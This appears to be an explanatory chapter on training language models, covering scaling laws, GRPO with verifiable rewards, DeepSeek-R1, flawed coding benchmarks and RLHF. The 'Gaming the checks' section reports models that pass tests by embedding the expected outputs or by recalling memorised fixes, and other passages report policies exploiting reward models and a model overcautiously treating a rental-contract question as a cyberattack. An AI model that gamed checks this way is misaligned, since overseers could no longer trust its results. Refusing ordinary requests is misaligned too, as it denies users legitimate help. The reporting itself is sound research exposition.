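The formula's predictive accuracy is less settled. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to training runs that used little computation and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much. The formula became clearly less accurate as the gap grew. Roberts and colleagues had more success with an extended version, which forecast the loss of a run with 33 times more computation to within 1.1 per cent. But most of a good model's loss is irreducible, so a small percentage error in the total can be a large percentage error in the part that training affects. For Chinchilla, 1.1 per cent of the loss would be 0.02, about 9 per cent of the 0.25 above the irreducible part.

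The floor is the most doubtful number, because it comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond the data. It also varies with the kind of model, which it should not do if it were simply the entropy of the text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits a curve with a floor to the losses of four models on one collection of web pages, and the floors range from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character. The floor also depends on the kind of text. For one of these models, it is 0.72 on web pages and 1.20 on poetry. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher floor for diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, than for ordinary ones. Part of that difference may come from the measurement, since the loss reported for diffusion models is only an upper bound. The fitted floor is still useful for planning a training run.

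Other researchers try to explain the curve instead of only fitting it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for data from measurable properties of the text, including how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer.

### Free labels and a limited supply

Next-token loss takes little human time because it uses text that people had already written for other reasons, such as news reports, manuals, novels and forum posts. Each word in that text also serves as a label. Developers still have to collect and filter the text. They can train any number of models on the same collection, as with the human-written answers in Christiano's example, but nobody had to write this text for training.

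The supply of text is large but finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the study, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The researchers expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or sooner if small models were trained on very large amounts of text.

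The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared this with single passes over varying amounts of new text. For models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens, and further passes were worth less. When the total training, including repeats, came to no more than 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss. Nearly all of these combined many passes with a model that was large for the amount of text. With a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters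 to 4 for one of 2 billion. The largest current models are far bigger, so these numbers may not apply to them.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues also fails when text is repeated. It adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so it predicts that a shortage of text raises the loss equally for small and large models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the loss rose more for larger models, because they memorise a small text more easily. A stronger penalty on large parameters, like the last term in AlphaGo Zero's loss, reduced the loss substantially, from 3.88 to 3.42 for a model with 257 million parameters and only 100 million tokens of text. Xu and colleagues then had the model also predict each next token from a copy of the text with some tokens randomly masked. They estimate that this helped as much as having 1.3 times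 the text, though it required extra computation.

Developers can also have a language model rewrite existing documents, for instance as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewrites in the training data rises with the computation available, from under 10 per cent in their smallest runs to 32 per cent in their largest. In their formula, the loss floor depends on this share, because training on text that differs from the test text adds a KL divergence between the two. Their largest model had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation, which suggests that the rewriter's ability doesn't limit what another model can learn from its rewrites. In a separate experiment with only 5 billion tokens of natural text, models trained partly on rewrites by a model of their own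 size did better than models trained only on repeats of the originals.

### What the loss leaves out

A low loss means that the model's probabilities match the text, whether or not the text is right. Suppose that a fifth of the writers who begin a sentence with "The capital of Australia is" continue with Sydney and the rest with Canberra. The lowest possible average loss is then the entropy, 0.72 bits, which a model reaches by giving Canberra 0.80 and Sydney 0.20. A model that gives the correct answer, Canberra, 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of 1.34 bits, so training will raise the probability it gives Sydney. The surrounding text can reduce this effect. If encyclopaedias rarely make the mistake, the model can learn to give Canberra nearly all the probability in a passage that reads like an encyclopaedia, but training will still favour predicting Sydney in a passage that reads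 like a careless forum post.

The loss also gives every token the same weight. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by one bit, whether that token is a drug dose or a comma. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty produce almost no gradient, since the predicted probability minus 1 is close to zero. But the tokens it is uncertain about aren't necessarily the important ones. A model may be just as unsure whether an author will write "big" or "large" as it is about the result of a calculation.

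Xu and colleagues examined the 0.1 per cent of positions where the masked copies had improved the loss most. Of these, 62.6 per cent were continuations of words or parts of words, 16.3 per cent were in non-English or transliterated text and 11.6 per cent were punctuation. The correct token was often "and", "of" or a comma. The same change lowered the average loss of their largest model only from 3.347 to 3.317, but it raised the model's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 10.2 points. The gain on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 2.2 points, and the model did no better than before on two of the eight measures. Lower loss tends to go with better answers, but the size of the reduction is a poor guide to how much the answers will improve.

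A single loss figure doesn't rank models for every purpose, because the choice of text determines which abilities a low loss reflects. In the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, training only on rewrites instead of only on natural text cut the loss on maths answers from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte. But on a broad collection of mostly web text, the model trained on 32 per cent rewrites had the lowest loss.

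Pre-training also never scores the model's own writing, because at every position the model continues text that a person wrote. In use, it has to continue its own output, including any earlier mistakes, and text by competent authors contains few examples of how to recover from them. Patel lists other problems that come from matching text. A model may invent plausible-sounding names, produce offensive material, or respond to a question with more questions because lists of questions are common in its training data.

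Developers can change some of this by training the model further, with the same loss, on questions followed by good answers and on harmful requests followed by refusals. But Patel notes that far too little existing writing takes the form of questions and answers. People have to write much of this training text specially, which is slow and expensive.

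## Automatic checks on answers in maths and code

If a program can check the answers to a question, nobody has to write a good one for the model to imitate. The model can write its own attempts, and training can make the successful ones more probable, much as self-play does in Go. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A program usually checks a maths answer by comparing it with an answer key. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the new code with chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. If the model writes a proof in a formal language such as Isabelle's, a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones.

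### Scoring answers against each other

Passing a check means little on a question that the model nearly always gets right, and a lot on one that it usually gets wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes this into account by comparing answers to the same question. The current policy writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is:

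Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, and two of them pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

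| Answers that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each passing answer | Advantage of each failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Programs avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, although writing the eight answers took as much computation as usual.

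In the first update after the policy has written its answers, the slopes are those of next-token loss on the model's own text, multiplied by the advantage. The update trains the model to imitate each passing answer, with a weight of 1.73, and pushes it away from each failing one, with a weight of 0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a false start in a passing answer gains probability along with the steps that led to the solution. Comparing answers partly corrects this. If all eight begin with the same sentence and are about equally long, the pushes on that sentence cancel out, because 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58, apart from rounding. The remaining pushes come from the places where passing answers differ from failing ones.

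The full objective, averaged over the group, also limits how far the policy can move:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the probability of the answer under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a passing answer's probability by more than 20 per cent, or lowering a failing answer's by more than 20 per cent, does not improve the objective further. This lets developers make several updates from one batch of answers while keeping the feedback roughly on-policy. The last term penalises KL divergence from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

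The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about the same size as the policy, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This is hard when a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation a second network would need. Lambert notes that this is also why GRPO usually needs many more answers per question. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. So GRPO's advantage is mostly that it uses fewer resources and is easier to set up.

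### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeekMath took its rewards from a learned reward model. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the same algorithm with rewards computed by rules. DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. One reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and another, weighted equally, on whether the model put its reasoning and answer between the required markers. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that, in long training runs, the model being trained exploits the reward model's errors.

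DeepSeek's checkable questions included 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. A proof checker can check only proofs written in a formal language, and these questions were in ordinary Chinese or English.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over 10,400 steps, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote about 5.3 million answers. The run took around 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. That is about 4 cents per answer for writing it, checking it and updating the model. At $1 a judgement, the lowest price Lambert gives for human preferences, having people judge every answer would have cost over $5 million.

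The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. The model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7 per cent. Its accuracy on the hardest of five levels in another collection of maths problems rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. DeepSeek took its maths training questions from competitions before 2023 and removed passages that matched the test questions, but concedes that this filter can't catch paraphrases.

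The answers also grew much longer, and the model went back over its own work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody had rewarded this rechecking directly, but answers that included it presumably passed more often, so training made them more probable.

The reward also did not penalise faults that had no effect on the final answer, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance on code.

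DeepSeek also used the checks to produce data that could train any model with ordinary next-token loss. It had a partly trained model write several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. Rules confirmed most of these, and a language model confirmed some by comparing them with a reference answer. This gave about 600,000 examples of successful reasoning. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and used the combined set to improve six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The company puts the total cost of R1-Zero, R1 and the examples at $294,000, excluding the base model.

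Researchers still use GRPO in 2026, with small variations. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) calls it widely used and applies it to a language model that learns Go. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same 1-or-0 reward as in the example above, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the rule-based check but drops the KL penalty. The methods of the leading AI companies are less certain. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher and later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, discussed them in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He believes the companies have also trained on models' critiques of their own work ever since OpenAI's o1, which began the current line of reasoning models, but says he wasn't at a company in that period and doesn't know for certain.

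### Correct answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

The rules of Go define what winning is, so the computed winner can't be wrong. A formal proof checker is almost as reliable, although the statement it checks may not express what the mathematician meant. Other checks only provide evidence that an answer is good. A correct final number can follow from faulty reasoning, and random guesses on DeepSeek's science questions, which had four to eight options, would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. A check can also reject a correct answer, for example if a program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. To avoid this when selecting maths examples, DeepSeek used software that can recognise equivalent expressions to compare answers.

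A more basic limitation of unit tests is that they check only some of the possible inputs, while a correct program, such as one that sorts a list, has to work on all of them. When DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems whose original tests weren't public, it had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions. The resulting tests can still miss a kind of mistake that none of those wrong solutions contained.

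The best recent measurements of how often tests are faulty come from benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real bug reports for open-source Python software. A model must change the code without seeing the tests, and it passes if the tests written for the original human fix succeed and nothing else breaks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, mainly tests that reject working solutions.

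In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one specific implementation. One task was to add support for type annotations to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a fix for three bugs but described only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

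The 59.4 per cent is a share of the audited tasks only, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, the audit was suited to finding tests that are too strict. Tests that accept incorrect solutions would mostly be among the tasks the model passed, which the audit didn't cover.

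OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. This audit also looked for tests so lenient that they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

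Leading models had meanwhile improved from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 percentage points, so at least 10 came from broken tasks. Some of these passes may have been good solutions that happened to match an undocumented requirement, but the score doesn't distinguish them from incomplete fixes.

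Both benchmarks were built to measure finished models, not to train them, so their error rates don't carry over directly to training data. But DeepSeek's 8,000 bug fixes also came from real bug reports with unit tests attached, so similar faults are likely there. Under GRPO, a faulty test can make a correct answer less probable. If two of eight answers fix a bug properly but only one uses the function name the tests require, that one gets an advantage of 2.65. The other gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers. If the tests require something impossible to guess, all eight answers fail and the computation is wasted.

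### Gaming the checks

A wrong answer that passes does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because training makes such answers more common. Suppose one of eight programs passes only because it contains the expected outputs, while the other seven are genuine attempts that fail. GRPO then gives the passing program an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. It therefore rewards such tricks most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve properly.

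Developers can hide the tests, as DeepSeek did for its competition problems, so that the model can't copy the expected outputs. DeepSeek's tests also included inputs large enough to make slow programs run out of time. Hidden tests still accept a partial fix if they don't cover the missing part, a fault OpenAI's reviewers found in 4 to 9 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks. Those figures don't measure how often models actually pass with incomplete work, which depends on the model as well as the tests.

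Models also pass tests by remembering the solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each reproduced original fixes or task text that it could only have got from training data. Such contamination raises scores just as a deliberate trick would. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI might benefit from discrediting a benchmark on which contamination raises its rivals' scores. However, OpenAI also reported the problem in its own model, and other researchers can check the faulty tests because the tasks are public.

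The adversary that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs had likewise learned only to beat one fixed opponent. Irving describes the same effect in a program that trains only to beat one weak player. It learns moves that work against that player, then loses badly to a strong one. He says this happened to him as an amateur when he played too many weak opponents.

### Carry-over to tasks without a check

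Planning research, advising a patient and writing a story have no answer key. If models that train on maths and code also get better at tasks like these, developers need far less human judgement. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the work of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, says the industry's default plan is to train models on tasks that have verifiers, use them on tasks that don't, and "sort of hope that it works out". Pfau considers this inadequate, partly because a model's answers might each look reasonable but together steer users away from a promising line of research.

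DeepSeek measured its model after each stage of training, so its results allow a partial test of the plan. The figures come from the journal version of its report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model instead of a person to score answers to open-ended requests. Codeforces is a site for programming competitions.

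| Training stage just completed | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| 800,000 examples of reasoning and general tasks | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with checks and learned preference rewards | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% | 92.3% |

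Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised the DeepSeek model's score on AIME, a maths competition, by 15 points. On two benchmarks of open-ended requests, its AlpacaEval score rose by 6 points and its Arena-Hard score fell by 4. Large gains on these benchmarks, of 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard, came only in the last stage of training, after DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning has limited influence on benchmarks of user preference.

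The gains from the last stage may overstate the improvement in helpfulness. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward on the judgements of a language model prompted in Arena-Hard's format, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly. This doesn't weaken the finding that checkable tasks alone did little. However, the benchmarks mostly contain everyday requests, so they are weaker evidence about long, difficult work such as planning research, where practice in careful reasoning might help more.

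Skills didn't transfer fully even between two kinds of programming. DeepSeek-R1's Codeforces rating was 2,029, compared with 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 solved 49.2 per cent of tasks and V3 solved 42.0 per cent. Guo and colleagues say they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on real software because checking changes to it takes so long. The faults in SWE-bench Verified probably hide some of the improvement, but they can hardly explain such a large difference between the gains on the two benchmarks.

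Irving thinks people give this bottleneck too much weight. His forecast that superintelligence will probably arrive within two to three years depends on models also becoming good at intuition and loose planning, which he thinks they will. He agrees that these skills lag behind maths and code, but "I don't think they lag by years". DeepSeek's results contradict him less than they might seem to, because he doesn't expect maths training to produce good judgement by itself. He expects some planning skills from coding and theorem-proving to carry over, but his main argument is about data. Models that are good at checkable tasks are already useful for tasks slightly beyond them. Developers can see from how people use the models which kinds of task are missing from training, then buy or generate examples. Repeating this gradually extends training to tasks that are harder to check.

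This is plausible, and it fits DeepSeek's experience that general abilities improved once the company trained on general tasks. But Irving gives few measurements to support the speed he expects, and he accepts that progress could be slower. The argument also depends on feedback being available for each new kind of task. He says that having models judge their own work helps on fuzzier tasks but eventually stops working.

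Irving is also much less confident that good behaviour will carry over than that skill will. In about 2022, he worked on DeepMind's Sparrow, a model that mostly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. When the team added poetry to its training, it still gave acceptable factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was far weaker than current models, and Irving accepts that stronger models may generalise better. But he says that Claude Fable, an Anthropic model from 2026, recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

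For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek trained its own product on examples annotated by people rather than relying on transfer, and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

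## How human preference judgements become a reward

DeepSeek's rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness came from models trained on judgements, because nobody has written a rule that computes either quality. Researchers have tried to write rules for narrower tasks. ROUGE, a long-standing measure of summary quality, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with people's choices between pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from a model trained to imitate human-written ones, ROUGE agreed with the human judge about 57 per cent of the time. When both came from a better model, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. ROUGE can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference, and a high score to one that uses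 nearly all the same words but mixes up who did what to whom.

Harmlessness is even harder to judge, because it depends on what someone does with the answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, gives the example of abusive text, which is harmful when a chatbot sends it to a customer but useful to someone building a filter for it. The researchers at first asked judges to mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how people would use the answers. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violence or denigrated a protected group.

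### Why judges compare answers

A person who knows what a good answer looks like could write one, score the model's answer, or choose between two of the model's answers. RLHF mostly relies on choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots, some with bodies quite unlike a human's. A person can see which of two attempts by a one-legged robot looks more like a backflip, even if they couldn't easily demonstrate one with the robot.

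Scores are also difficult because one judge's 7 may be another's 5, and the same judge may become stricter over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also ran a test without human error, using a simulated judge whose answers were computed from the true reward. On the robotics tasks, training on its comparisons worked much better than training on its exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

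Comparisons also let a model do better than the people whose work it first imitated. Stiennon and colleagues began with models trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. After training on preferences, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that judges preferred to the users' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate, the figure was 43 per cent. This doesn't prove that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them. To test that, the researchers would have had to pay people to spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate as the judges spent comparing them, which they considered too expensive.

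### Fitting the reward model

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned from human-written answers. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and a judge picks the best one. Developers then turn a copy of the language model into a reward model by replacing its last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number r for the whole answer.

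The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into a prediction:

P(judge prefers A to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A 1.5 and answer B 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent. The loss is once again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

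loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

| Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the judge prefers A | Loss if the judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 3.049 |

If the judge prefers A, the slope of the loss is −0.269 for r(A) and +0.269 for r(B). With a step size of 1, r(A) rises to 1.77 and r(B) falls to 0.23, which raises the predicted probability that the judge prefers A to 82 per cent. If the judge prefers B, the slope is +0.731 for r(A) and −0.731 for r(B), so this more surprising judgement moves the rewards much further. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters rather than the rewards directly, so its rewards for other answers also change.

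Elo chess ratings use the same formula. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 paper about an assistant built at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues equate a reward gap of 1 with about 174 Elo points.

If many judges see the same pair and 73 per cent of them prefer A, the upward and downward pushes balance at a gap of 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer A, not how much better A is. If every judge prefers A because B has one spelling mistake, each new judgement widens the gap, even though the answers are almost equally useful. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that a judge chooses at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted preference could never exceed 95 per cent.

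The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward wouldn't change them. Both OpenAI teams used this freedom to shift their rewards so that human-written answers averaged zero. Because every answer gets a single number, the formula also can't represent circular preferences, in which a group of judges prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Judges can produce several comparisons at once by ranking more than two answers. Ouyang and colleagues had judges rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

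### Training the policy

The policy now writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. For a prompt x and an answer y, the total reward is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, normally the policy before this stage of training. The average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Training therefore maximises the average predicted reward minus β times the KL divergence.

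Suppose an answer has a predicted reward of 2.0 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. With β at 0.05, as in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the penalty is 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15 and the total reward is 1.85. A second answer has a predicted reward of 2.5, but the policy has become e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as likely as the reference model to write it. Its penalty is 1.0, so its total reward is only 1.5. Such large ratios are common because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small changes to each one multiply. The logarithm averaged 14 for one of Stiennon and colleagues' two final policies and 18 for the other.

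The penalty discourages the policy from writing the same kind of answer every time. It also keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Otherwise, the policy can learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. Developers disagree about how strong the penalty needs to be. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, a fiftieth of Stiennon and colleagues' value, and suspected that they could have left the penalty out.

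All three language-model projects used PPO to adjust the policy. Ouyang and colleagues found that this training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. They reversed much of the drop by adding a third term to the objective, the ordinary next-token objective on pre-training text. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

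Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week for five weeks. To check that the newer data was better and not just more plentiful, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used only comparisons of the original model's answers. The other used equal shares of comparisons from the original model, from answers that an early reward model had selected, and from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This provides some of the missing evidence for Lambert's view that on-policy data matters, though it comes from a single pair of runs and doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons from RLHF-trained policies.

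Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the result that, for any reward r, the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels out when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The gap can therefore be computed from the probabilities that the policy and π_ref give the two answers, and training can minimise the same loss as before by changing the policy directly. If β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the gap is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14. The predicted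 probability that A is preferred is then only 53 per cent, so another judgement in favour of A would push the probabilities further apart. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results at least as good as PPO's with almost no tuning. It leaves open whether the resulting policy performs as well on unfamiliar prompts. DPO also needs as many human judgements as training with a reward model, and a fixed set of pairs provides no feedback on the new kinds of answer that the policy learns to write.

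### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested how little human time this kind of training needs. They used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as walking, and seven Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Each task had a reward, such as the game score, but the researchers hid it from the learning program, blanking out the part of the screen that showed the score. They used the reward only to measure the results.

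Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the method. They read a short description of the task, and before judging a game they played it for five minutes. They then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in which better things happened. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The robotics tasks used 700 comparisons each and the games 5,500 each, which took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time per task.

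In an Atari run, the program played for 50 million time steps, which would take about 926 hours to watch. The clips in 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, or 0.55 per cent of the total. Christiano and colleagues report that humans gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions. The reward model supplied the feedback for the rest.

On the robotics tasks, the programs trained on human judgements did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results on the games varied. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because the clips were too short and confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a similar program trained on the true score. It is hard to pass other cars by chance, so the score gave little to learn from, whereas the judges rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each result with human judges comes from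 a single run, so the results for individual games are uncertain.

Tasks that already have a reward don't need human comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward. The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

The timing of the judgements mattered as well as their number. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start of training, a Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from clips of early play, so it rewarded the program only for that part.

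### The price of a judgement

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and the reward model makes human feedback affordable at that scale. One training run by Stiennon and colleagues used a million summaries. Having people judge all of them would cost $1 million at $1 per judgement, the bottom of Lambert's price range for 2026. The 64,832 comparisons the researchers collected would cost about $65,000 at the same price, and the resulting reward model can score any number of runs, as long as its predictions remain accurate.

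The prompts don't all have to come from people. Bai and colleagues trained their policy on 137,000 prompts from conversations with crowd workers and 369,000 written by a language model. The training also takes little computation. Ouyang and colleagues used about 65 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, to train the largest InstructGPT on human-written answers and then on preferences, compared with 3,640 to pre-train the underlying model, GPT-3. Yet judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

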